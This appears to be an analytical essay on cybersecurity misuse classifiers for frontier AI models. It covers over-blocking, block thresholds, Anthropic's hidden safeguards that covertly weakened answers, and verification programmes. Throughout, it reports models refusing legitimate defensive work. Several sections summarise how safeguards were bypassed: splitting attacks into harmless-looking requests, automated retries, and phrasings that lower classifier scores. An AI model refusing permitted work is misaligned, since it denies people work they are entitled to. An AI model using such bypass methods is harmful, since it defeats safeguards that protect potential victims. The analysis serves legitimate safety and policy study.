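*Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, by the technology reseller WWT, gives nearly the opposite advice. It recommends that every company that defends software get at least one account verified before the next incident, and says some applicants report approval within a business day. Verification is cheaper than running a large model and keeps the strongest models available. It doesn't protect against an outage, a change in the provider's rules or a classifier that still makes mistakes on approved accounts, so a company that can afford both has reason to do both.

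### The argument that over-blocking lowers safety

Willison suspects that constraints meant to make people safer may be having the opposite effect. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, makes a related point in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), where he says that restricting defenders while attackers can still get capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage. A full version of the argument has four premises:

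1. Blocks drive honest users away from guarded models.
2. Those users move to tools with fewer safeguards.
3. The developer can no longer see what they do.
4. Their demand makes the less guarded tools stronger, which also helps attackers.

Some blocked users do leave, as Hugging Face and Ng's team show, but the evidence is anecdotal. People who leave in anger are more likely to write about it than people who accept a weaker model and carry on. Campbell and colleagues measured a higher refusal rate for Claude than for an open-weight model, which gives defenders a reason to switch, but the study didn't follow what the students did next.

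A blocked user can take the fallback model or apply for access. The fallback works when the weaker model allows the task and can do it. It didn't help Hugging Face, because both Opus and Fable largely refused, or the product engineer who writes ./techtipsy, because the older model also blocked protective work. The engineer had considered applying to Anthropic's programme but objected to waiting several business days, showing an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. These objections matter most to someone who needs an answer the same day or whose code is confidential. A tester who does the same kind of work every week has more to gain from applying.

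Some blocked defenders can't switch to another model. Campbell and colleagues expect people who work under an organisation's rules to stay with safety-trained models, while attackers use whichever models they like. If an employer approves only one model, a block leaves the employee with no AI help. The lost work could also lower safety, but the other three premises wouldn't apply.

The premise that the new tools have fewer safeguards has the best evidence. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Saebo and colleagues also found that GLM-5.3 refused almost nothing. Users can also remove an open-weight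 model's safeguards by modifying it.

The move of legitimate users to less guarded models matters less than it seems, because misuse safeguards exist to stop harmful users. An honest incident responder doesn't become a threat by using an unguarded model. The responder may lose capability, but that loss is small if open-weight models are nearly as good as guarded ones. If they are much worse, defenders who switch lose a lot, but fewer will choose to switch.

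The developer loses sight of blocked users almost by definition when they switch to a model they run in-house. If they use an open-weight model on a hosting company's servers, that company could keep logs and close accounts, although it may have no programme for detecting misuse. Losing sight of attackers does real harm, but no attack goes undetected when the users who leave are honest.

When blocked users leave, the change in traffic can mislead a developer about its own classifier. Suppose a developer handles a hypothetical 1,000 sessions from penetration testers and blocks half of them, and handles 99,000 other sessions and blocks 0.5%. The overall block rate is just under 1%. If half of the testers leave, it falls to about 0.75%. The developer would see a quarter fewer blocks per session and probably fewer complaints, although the classifier had not improved. The developer would also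 have fewer false positives from security work to learn from.

The weakest premise is that demand from blocked users strengthens the other tools. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.2 climbed quickly up the usage charts of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, and that some people fear US safeguards will push customers to Chinese companies. But the model was already rising before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and it offered strong coding ability at a lower price. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) lists cost, privacy and control as the reasons companies adopt open-weight models. Security professionals are also a small part of the market for a general coding model.

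Users who run the model on their own servers may pay Z.ai nothing, since GLM-5.2 has a permissive licence. They can still help the company by publicising the model, reporting bugs and building a reputation that attracts paying customers. Z.ai wants defenders among its users. When it released GLM-5.3 in August, it promised the world an "open shield" and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws. This marketing doesn't show how much of Z.ai's growth comes from people whom other developers blocked.

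Stronger open models also help both attackers and defenders. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious users can do, and acknowledge that the same abilities can help defenders. So even if blocking did speed up open model development, the effect on safety would depend on whether attackers or defenders made better use of the models.

### Usage data that would settle the matter

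A developer could measure how many users its blocks drive away by comparing accounts that narrowly missed a block with accounts that narrowly got one. Their requests are much alike, so later differences between the two groups are probably due to the block. Suppose that 30% of the accounts just below the blocking threshold stop sending security work within a month, and 42% of those just above it do (invented figures). The blocks would then have driven away about 12 in every 100 blocked accounts near the threshold. The developer would have to review a sample of these accounts to find out how many belonged to attackers, whom the block is partly meant to drive away.

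The drop in blocks from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 also gives Anthropic a natural experiment. If blocking had driven security professionals away, some should have come back in the following months. If they didn't, that would suggest that price or privacy mattered more, or that people who have set up their own servers don't bother to switch back.

The developer can't see where departing users go, but OpenRouter and the vendors of multi-model products could count how often a user sends a refused request to another model within a few minutes, and which model then answers it. These records would miss people who run models in-house. To cover them, researchers would need to survey incident responders and penetration testers, including some who were never blocked, about which tools they used before and why they changed. Comparing Z.ai's revenue from security customers before and after rival developers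 tightened or loosened their safeguards would help show whether any of this demand makes its models stronger.

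## How developers set the threshold

Whether a block is worth making depends on how likely misuse is and on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a request is misuse, *C* the cost of blocking a legitimate request, and *H* the harm that blocking a malicious one would prevent. Allowing the request costs *pH* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Blocking is cheaper when *pH* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

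*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose a wrong block costs a user $50 in lost time and a missed attack does $100,000 of damage (both figures are invented). The developer should then block a request when the probability that it is malicious exceeds 50/100,050, or about 0.05%. Among requests at that threshold, the developer blocks about 2,000 legitimate ones for every malicious one, and those 2,000 wrong blocks cost as much as the attack. A developer can therefore have good reason to block requests it believes are almost certainly harmless.

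If a missed attack would do $1 billion of damage, the threshold for blocking a request falls to about a one in 20 million chance that it is an attack. No classifier can distinguish risks that small, so a developer who takes the danger seriously ends up blocking whole subjects, as Anthropic did with biology when it launched Fable 5.

The probability *p* that a request is malicious depends on the base rate as well as the classifier's suspicion score. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a certain score is ten times as common among malicious requests as among legitimate ones. About one in 1,000 requests with that score (0.1%) is then malicious, which is above the 0.05% threshold. Among customers for whom only one request in a million is malicious, about one in 100,000 requests with the same score (0.001%) is malicious, so the developer should let such requests through. This is the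 basic argument for giving looser limits to customers whose work the developer has checked.

### Fallback and rival tools

Fallback lowers *C*, because the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. If *C* drops from $50 to $5, the threshold falls to about 0.005%, so the developer can justify blocking requests ten times less likely to be misuse. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it launched Fable 5, calling an answer from Opus 4.8 "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

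But the attacker also gets the weaker model's answer. If Opus 4.8 gives an attacker 90% of the help that Fable 5 would, the block prevents only $10,000 of the $100,000 in harm, and the threshold goes back up to 0.05%. So fallback justifies wider blocking only if honest users still get a larger share of the stronger model's help than attackers do. Opus 4.8's own safeguards help because they block exploit development, but they also block it for penetration testers.

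Fallback can also make a false positive worse. paddo points to tests in which Anthropic attacked Fable 5.1 with its production safeguards on. In one test, the classifiers sent 64% of requests to a weaker model, and every successful attack came through that model's answers. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the weaker model received the requests that looked most suspicious. Anthropic also found that fallback models answer some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused, so blocking those requests made a harmful answer more likely.

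*H* is lower when attackers can get similar help from other tools. If an open-weight model could give an attacker 90% of the same help, a block without fallback would prevent $10,000 of harm and each mistaken block would cost $50, so the threshold would rise to about 0.5%. If the other tool were just as good, *H* would be zero and no block would be worth its cost. Anthropic followed this logic in its July rule on vulnerability searches, which treated a search as high-risk only if other widely available models could not find the same flaws.

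A developer can also reduce *H* by limiting what users receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model directly, and much lower when the user gets only a specific output, such as a patch or a security alert. Claude Security works this way. It uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code for flaws and suggest fixes, and it is available to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers, most of whom cannot prompt the model directly.

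### Where the rule breaks down

Misuse is too rare for a developer to measure *p* well near the threshold. If reviewers check 1,000 requests with the same score and find no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, six times the 0.05% threshold in the $100,000 example. They would have to check about 6,000 requests without finding any misuse to be reasonably sure the rate is below that threshold. For the billion-dollar attack, they would have to check about 60 million.

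Attackers change their requests when a classifier blocks them, so *p*, the chance that a call gets harmful help, doesn't stay fixed. Anthropic tests for this with an automated attacker that can call the guarded model up to 400 times, sees which calls the classifier blocks, and can go back and try another approach. If each call had an independent 1% chance of getting harmful help, an attacker making 400 calls would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

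Trajectory Labs, one of the companies Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1, got further by hiding its goal, splitting attacks into requests for fixes, worked examples and small utilities, all of which Anthropic's rules allow. In four sessions, a less capable model then helped turn the results into a working exploit. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable's contribution, so these sessions may not be evidence of much uplift. Even so, they show why a threshold applied to one request at a time can miss an attack made of harmless-looking parts.

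*C* also varies widely between users, which a single value doesn't reflect. In the earlier example of a company under active attack, a two-day delay cost about $190,000. With that figure as *C* and $100,000 as *H*, the developer should block only if misuse is more than about 66% likely. If the same request came from somebody who would lose $50, the threshold would be more than a thousand times lower.

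The developer sets the threshold, but other people bear most of the harm when the classifier is wrong. Users lose time to wrong blocks, and the victims of a missed attack may never have heard of the developer. The developer loses some revenue when it blocks too much, and risks bad publicity, lawsuits or government action when it blocks too little. If it considers only its own losses, it may be too lax about attacks that nobody can trace to its model and too strict about harmless bypasses that attract attention.

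### The safety margin

According to Anthropic, the safety margin means a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin compensates for errors in the classifier's scores. Some harmful requests get scores that are too low, and a lower threshold catches more of them. The trade-off is the same as in the formula, since a request that is 99% likely to be benign still has a 1% chance of being harmful, which is far above a threshold of 0.05%.

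Setting the threshold below the point of real danger also protects against small bypasses. For example, a classifier might rate suspicion from 0 to 100, scoring a request for a working exploit at 80 and a request to look for a common flaw at 50, with real danger beginning at 70. If an attacker finds a phrasing that lowers scores by 20 points, the exploit request scores 60. A threshold of 70 would let it through, but a threshold of 40 would still block it. The flaw search would drop to 30 and get through, but the developer had blocked it only as a precaution.

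A trick that lowered the exploit's score by 45 points would get it through at either threshold. The margin also helps little when an attacker splits up a task, because each piece really is mild.

A wide margin probably also leads to more reports of bypasses, because it blocks more harmless material, and getting any of that material past the block counts as a bypass. Anthropic considered all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June to be minor ones of this kind. To judge how serious a reported bypass is, readers therefore need to know what the model did afterwards.

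### Three ways to cut false positives

A developer can reduce false positives by raising the threshold, improving the classifier or changing the rules. This table uses invented numbers to show how each change could reduce them by 60%.

| Change | Legitimate requests blocked | Malicious requests let through |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 1,000 | 5 |
| Raise the threshold | 400 | 15 |
| Improve the classifier | 400 | 5 |
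| Allow vulnerability searches | 400 | 5 under the new rules, 25 under the old ones |

Raising the threshold of an unchanged classifier can never reduce the number of malicious requests that get through, and usually increases it. A better classifier distinguishes malicious requests from legitimate ones more accurately, so the developer can block fewer honest users without letting more malicious requests through.

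A rule change affects what counts as a mistake. In the table's last row, 20 attackers get help they couldn't get before, but the developer no longer counts these cases as misses because it now permits the task. Allowing the task may still be right if it helps defenders more, and the formula supports allowing it if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

### Hidden safeguards at the launch of Fable 5

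Anthropic accepted a wide margin so that it could launch Fable 5 quickly on 9 June, but it treated requests aimed at developing frontier language models differently. The launch system card announced safeguards for these requests that the user wouldn't see. thezvi quotes the methods: rewriting the prompt, using steering vectors (numbers added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour), or applying a small amount of extra training. Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively.

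Anthropic reversed this policy within 48 hours. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that people can probe visible safeguards, so making them robust enough takes time. The company said hidden safeguards "can be targeted more narrowly", with very few false positives. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes. An attacker who sees every block can keep rephrasing a request until it gets through, so a developer needs a wider margin for visible safeguards.

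A hidden false positive does more damage than a visible one. A researcher who sees a notice can switch models or complain, while one who gets a secretly weakened answer may build on it for weeks. Suppose visible safeguards produce 1,000 wrong blocks at $50 each, and hidden ones produce only 100 at $1,000 each. The hidden safeguards would cost twice as much despite making a tenth as many errors. Hidden safeguards also prevent outsiders from counting errors. The June test with exam questions worked only because each block returned an error message.

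Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and made flagged requests fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, with API users given a reason for the refusal. By its own account, it gave up some precision to do so, but it gave no figure for the extra false positives in its statement. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the category, a rule change that would have removed these blocks entirely.

### Export controls and a stricter classifier

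On Friday 12 June, after learning that Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, government officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down its two new models, citing a "national security threat" without further details. The government sent a letter imposing export controls at about 5:30 p.m., and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

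The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, who hoped that Anthropic "remediates the safety issue, the export control is lifted", and Fable returns to general release.

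The controls ended on 30 June, after Anthropic trained the stricter classifier that also interrupts more routine coding. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes commerce secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

Anthropic found that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, and said the bypass exposed only routine defensive work. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is right, harm to the public can hardly explain this change. But missing a bypass had become more expensive for Anthropic, which had lost two and a half weeks of sales of its best public model. A developer in that position has reason to block even a harmless bypass if the government is worried about it.

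The officials' case was more reasonable at the time than this suggests. Someone had bypassed the safeguards on an exceptionally capable hacking model within three days of its release, and nobody yet knew whether the technique would work on more dangerous requests. But the pressure was one-sided, because a single report can bring a bypass to the White House's attention, while the new classifier interrupted programmers at many different companies, each of whom lost a little time.

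Government influence on thresholds is likely to continue. Anthropic has promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards for testing before release, notify them of significant jailbreaks, and share the new safeguards it builds in response. If the tests count only bypasses, they will push developers to set lower thresholds. Testers could avoid this by also measuring how often the safeguards block a fixed set of legitimate security tasks.

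### Fable 5.1 and the 60% figure

Customers were pushing for fewer interventions. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents the September release as a response to customer feedback on safeguards, price and data retention.

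The best-known figure from that release is a reduction of about 60%, but accounts differ on what was reduced. Axios reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes a 60% reduction in false positives, and paddo reports both. An intervention can be a correct block, so the two measures would usually differ. A per-session average also doesn't show how many sessions still have at least one intervention. A session that goes from five interventions to two has 60% fewer, but the user is still interrupted.

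ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that false positives fell "in part" because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them. Blocking a difficult search in source code was therefore correct under the July rules but a mistake under the September ones. This rule change would have produced some of the improvement even if the classifier had become no better at telling attackers from defenders.

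Anthropic says its revised policy, which allows vulnerability searches, also led to fewer blocks on secure coding, patching and incident response, which it had never meant to block. This is probably because a classifier trained to stop vulnerability searches also flags similar work, such as patching. Once Anthropic allowed the searches, it no longer needed a safety margin around them.

Some evidence suggests that accuracy also improved. Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5 against the automated attacker with 400 calls. The attacker's tasks included ransomware, data theft and remote exploitation, all of which Anthropic still blocks, so the new rule on vulnerability searches can't explain the result. If Anthropic had only raised the threshold, Fable 5.1 should have done worse. The share of the 60% that came from accuracy rather than the rules is unknown, but Anthropic could measure it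 by running both classifiers on the same stored traffic with vulnerability searches removed.

The meaning of the 60% cut in interventions also depends on its baseline. Anthropic's system card compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 at launch, before the stricter classifier arrived in July. If the 60% figure uses the July version as its baseline instead, part of the cut only undid the increase that followed the export controls. For example, if the July classifier raised interventions from 100 to 125, a 60% cut would bring them down to 50, which is half the launch level.

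Anthropic still gave Fable 5.1 a wider margin than Opus 5, citing Fable 5.1's greater cyber capabilities. This agrees with the formula, since a more capable model can do more harm and so needs a lower threshold. As models improve, developers will have to keep making their classifiers more accurate to stop false positives from rising.

### What Fable 5.2 changed

Anthropic kept the same arrangement for Fable 5.2 in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public model and refers organisations that need fewer restrictions to Anthropic's recently expanded verification programmes.

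Pogorelec reported that cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60% in early testing. If this measured the same thing as September's figure, Fable 5.2 would block only 16% as much cybersecurity work as Fable 5 did. If the new safeguards are as strong as those on Fable 5.1, as Anthropic believes, a higher threshold alone can't explain the drop, so better accuracy or further changes to the rules must account for at least part of it.

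### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI first decides whether a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks, GPT-6 Cyber has a cybersecurity rating of Critical, while the older GPT-5.6 Cyber is one level lower, at High. API models at either level get additional automated monitoring. The rating works as a rough estimate of *H*.

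OpenAI mentions separate thresholds for its monitoring but doesn't give their values, and Anthropic doesn't give any for its margin either. Exact numbers would help attackers stay just below them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from someone fixing the code or planning to attack it. According to the company's current developer documentation, the monitoring systems are still being calibrated, as they were in February.

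OpenAI limits accounts based on suspicious activity that builds up over time, which can reveal more than a single request. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and one kind of request is twice as common from attackers as from other customers. A single request of that kind is almost worthless as evidence. After 15 of them, if they were independent, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker would be about 77%. But the calculation is badly wrong for penetration testers, who might send 15 such requests in a morning as part of their job.

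A wrong suspension also costs more than a wrong block. If a week without the model costs an organisation $20,000 and *H* is still $100,000, OpenAI should suspend the account only when misuse is more than about 17% likely. That is over 300 times the threshold for a block that costs $50. Rerouting a request to a weaker model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, costs the user less, so it requires less evidence.

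OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests from API customers whose data it has agreed not to keep, sometimes in the middle of a response. It probably does this because it can't look for patterns in traffic it hasn't stored. These customers get more privacy but may see more requests blocked.

Google is working with Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft has five levels, each several times more serious than the one below. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating regardless of its other scores. If governments accepted such a scale, a developer could cite a low rating as a reason not to tighten its classifier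 after a minor bypass. The scale doesn't cover how suspicious an ordinary request must be before a classifier blocks it, and Google's part in drafting it doesn't show where the company sets that threshold for Gemini.

### Whether the wide margin was worth it

As with biology, the main argument for Fable 5's wide margin is that it allowed an earlier release, when the realistic alternative was to keep everyone on Opus 4.8. The large majority of sessions had no fallback, and in those sessions users got essentially the full performance of Mythos 5.

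Critics can reply that much of the safety margin added very little protection. Anthropic itself described what Amazon's researchers obtained as routine defensive work, and within twelve weeks of the launch it was allowing vulnerability searches in source code on a more capable model. The people the precaution hindered were mostly security professionals, who had the most to gain from the new model.

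The disagreement is largely about *C*, the cost of a wrong block. Suppose a wider margin blocks 10,000 more requests a month, two of them from attackers who would each do $100,000 of damage. If each wrong block costs $50, the wider margin costs about $500,000 and prevents $200,000 of harm. If fallback reduces the cost of each wrong block to $5, the total falls to about $50,000. The $5 figure is plausible for a student with a question about network security, but much too low for a researcher whose agent stops halfway through an audit. Whether the wider margin is worthwhile therefore depends on who sends the requests that fall within it.

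Whether Anthropic's margin is justified depends partly on whether a narrower one would have stopped the same attacks. In the benchmark by Saebo and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra blocked exploits as completely as Claude Opus 5.5 did while refusing far less code analysis. But the benchmark didn't include disguised requests, which the margin is meant to catch. Running the same jailbreak attempts against both models would show how much protection the extra refusals add.

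## Looser limits for verified professionals

A developer can set different thresholds for different customers. If it checks who they are, it can identify a group in which misuse is rare and let that group do work it blocks for everyone else.

Suppose that one in 1,000 requests for a working exploit (0.1%) comes from an attacker, and that blocking is worthwhile when the chance of misuse is above 0.05%, as in the earlier example. The developer should then block these requests. Suppose it now adds the document check imagined earlier, which 80% of honest professionals but only 2% of attackers can pass (all these numbers are invented). Among people who pass, about one request in 40,000 is malicious (0.0025%), so the developer should allow their requests. Among everyone else, the share rises to about one in 200 (0.5%), which strengthens the case for blocking their requests.

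If a successful attack would do $100,000 of damage, the check could be fairly poor, because verified users would only just reach the threshold even if 40% of attackers passed. At $10 million of damage, the threshold falls to about one in 200,000, and the check must let through fewer than 0.4% of attackers. So it makes sense to ask for more proof before allowing more dangerous work, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes both do.

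### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Before October 2026, Anthropic gave security professionals trusted access through two programmes. Project Glasswing offered Claude Mythos to organisations that secure the most critical software, and the original Cyber Verification Program offered one level of access to other models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, each including Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

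| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking that suspected flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development, offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids; research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
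| Users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Proof | Identity or business check; description of the work | Also evidence of testing skill or credentials | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Security controls | Multi-factor sign-in; API keys replaced weekly | Also phishing-resistant sign-in, background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound traffic | Also single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
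| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. An in-house team must show that its employer runs a serious security programme, for instance with a current certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The team must also prove its own skill, with evidence such as certifications or a redacted test report. An established testing firm needs only one credential in its own name, such as accreditation from the industry body CREST or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known security flaws. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

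Some activities are banned at every tier, including extortion, election interference, physical damage and denial-of-service attacks. These bans apply even when the system's owner consents, so a tester whose client wants to know whether its website can handle a flood of traffic has to use another tool.

Approval covers only independent bug bounty research and work on the applicant's own systems. Serving customers requires a second application, and serving them without approval is grounds for removal. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

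### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that frontier models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. OpenAI had just divided Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for security professionals, into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Authorised penetration tests, red teaming, exploit development |
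| Who may apply | Adults, organisations and governments | Organisations |
| Models with looser limits | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | Also GPT-6 Astra, the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models, and GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No | With separate approval |
| Proof | Identity check for individuals; business check for organisations if requested | Separate approval with stronger verification |
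| Security controls | A physical security key for individuals | Single sign-on; a list of approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber through the API |

OpenAI's help pages don't list seat limits or target review times. OpenAI defines abuse mainly by whether the owner permitted the work, while Anthropic bans a list of activities. OpenAI's rules forbid dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond what the owner authorised.

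Blue makes almost no difference to offensive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of how often models complete advanced requests, such as bypassing authentication or developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which only Red customers can use, completed 95.0%.

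Blue removed the system-level safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, so nearly all the remaining refusals must have come from the model's own training. Exempting a penetration tester from the classifier therefore achieves little unless the developer also provides a model trained to help with such work. Blue is meant for malware analysis and incident response, which the test doesn't cover, and the exemption may help much more there.

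Blue users also get standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest models. A defender who wants looser limits has to choose an older model, such as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI may want stronger evidence before loosening limits on models that can do more damage, since it delayed Astra after safety tests showed critical hacking abilities. Blue users whose employer has Red approval can still get reduced refusals on Astra and the GPT-6.1 models, because the employer's record makes up for what OpenAI doesn't know about the employee.

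### Biology and chemistry

Professionals approved for security work are still subject to Anthropic's biology safeguards. Biologists, and presumably medicinal chemists, apply instead through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the programme gives vetted life scientists access to Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards.

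The benefit of verification depends on the field. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific research tasks for agents, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. Judging by these scores, a physicist would gain almost nothing from verification, but the scores don't measure the benefit to someone who designs drugs full-time.

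For the selected institutions in its life-science programme, OpenAI allows its models to give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects.

### A bug bounty hunter, a testing firm and a hospital

An individual bug bounty hunter can apply for Defense Access on any paid Claude plan. Applicants show a government photo ID, describe their work, and may have to take a live selfie. Once approved, they can use Claude to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, as long as the research stays within the bounty programme's rules. Developing a full exploit requires Red Team Access, which individuals can't get, so if a programme pays only for a full exploit, the hunter has to write it without Claude's help.

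OpenAI would offer Blue to the same hunter. OpenAI requires a paid plan, an identity check and at least two secure sign-in methods, including a physical security key. The hunter also needs explicit authorisation to test somebody else's systems, and a bounty programme's published rules should provide it.

A testing firm with four employees and no industry accreditation can still qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, advertises its services publicly, employs two testers with offensive security certifications, and supplies recent proof of client work. A firm founded nine months ago would fail the first requirement, but a recent CVE credit in the firm's name would exempt it from all four.

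The firm then has to register its testing as a managed service. Its own staff must operate Claude, and clients may receive only finished reports that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week, so the whole process would take three weeks if both reviews finished on schedule. In the meantime the firm can practise on its own network but can't use its new access for a paying client.

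The firm's position at OpenAI is less clear. Daybreak users may test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation, which seems to cover penetration tests. But OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* restricts access to internal work and excludes "externally offered security services". On a plain reading, that rules out most of what the firm does. OpenAI refers externally facing work to a separate Daybreak Partner Program, so the firm should ask about that program before relying on Red for a contract.

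A hospital's security team fits the programmes best. It can get Defense Access as an organisation and use it to read logs, analyse malware and investigate a break-in. OpenAI's Blue covers much the same work. Running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify the hospital for Specialized Access. If the hospital hires outside penetration testers, their firm needs its own approval.

On a Claude Enterprise plan, the hospital's administrator can give the looser limits only to the security team, but on a Team plan they apply to every user, including the doctors. Because Anthropic's biology safeguards stay on, an agent that searches medical records for signs of tampering might still trigger the biology classifier.

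Anthropic also has a programme that provides on-site engineers to defenders of critical infrastructure. It is starting with power grids, water systems and transport networks (Anthropic, 2026), so hospitals may have to wait.

### Blocks that remain after approval

Anthropic warns verified users that they may still encounter refusals and classifier blocks on work their tier allows. Such blocks count as classifier errors. OpenAI also warns that even customers with Red may encounter system-level blocks and model refusals.

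OpenAI's August test gives some idea of how common refusals were. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier model for approved users that security researchers had complained about, completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests. GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%, but even at that rate, an agent making 20 such requests would have about a 64% chance of at least one refusal if the outcomes were independent.

Other blocks come from the settings. On most of Anthropic's business products, an administrator has to assign the access to particular workspaces or roles before it takes effect. If an organisation exceeds its seat limit for Red Team Access in the developer console, every workspace loses access until the organisation removes somebody. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, and Codex app users have to switch it on before making a request. A tester who forgets this will see what looks like a false positive, although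 the classifier is working as configured.

Anthropic's programme page and OpenAI's Daybreak help pages don't give the number of applicants, the approval rate, or the number of verified accounts found to be abusing their access. Anthropic attributes slow red-team reviews to "high demand". The closest available figure is for Glasswing, which Anthropic extended to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Its partners found many vulnerabilities, but Anthropic acknowledges that cyber risk has not yet fallen enough. Without approval and abuse rates, outsiders can't tell whether the real checks are closer to the 2% or the 40% in the example above.

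### Identity papers, stored data and delay

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, Daybreak applicants must be willing to share extended personally identifying information. This is a problem for researchers who work under pseudonyms, and a leaked list of verified hackers would be useful to criminals and hostile governments. Identity checks are also better for enforcing bans than for proving good intentions. Many criminals have passports, but a banned user who can open a new email account in minutes can't easily get a new passport.

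Members also give up some privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance in return for models without filters. Some blocks remain, so calling the models unfiltered is too generous. Under the 30-day retention rule, Anthropic may store stolen passwords or patient records from an incident responder's traffic. Anthropic says it needs the data to catch misuse, which is reasonable when it has just relaxed the safeguards that would have stopped that misuse.

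Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can keep zero data retention for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing a system that runs its safety checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI handles retention separately, so joining Daybreak neither grants nor removes an exemption.

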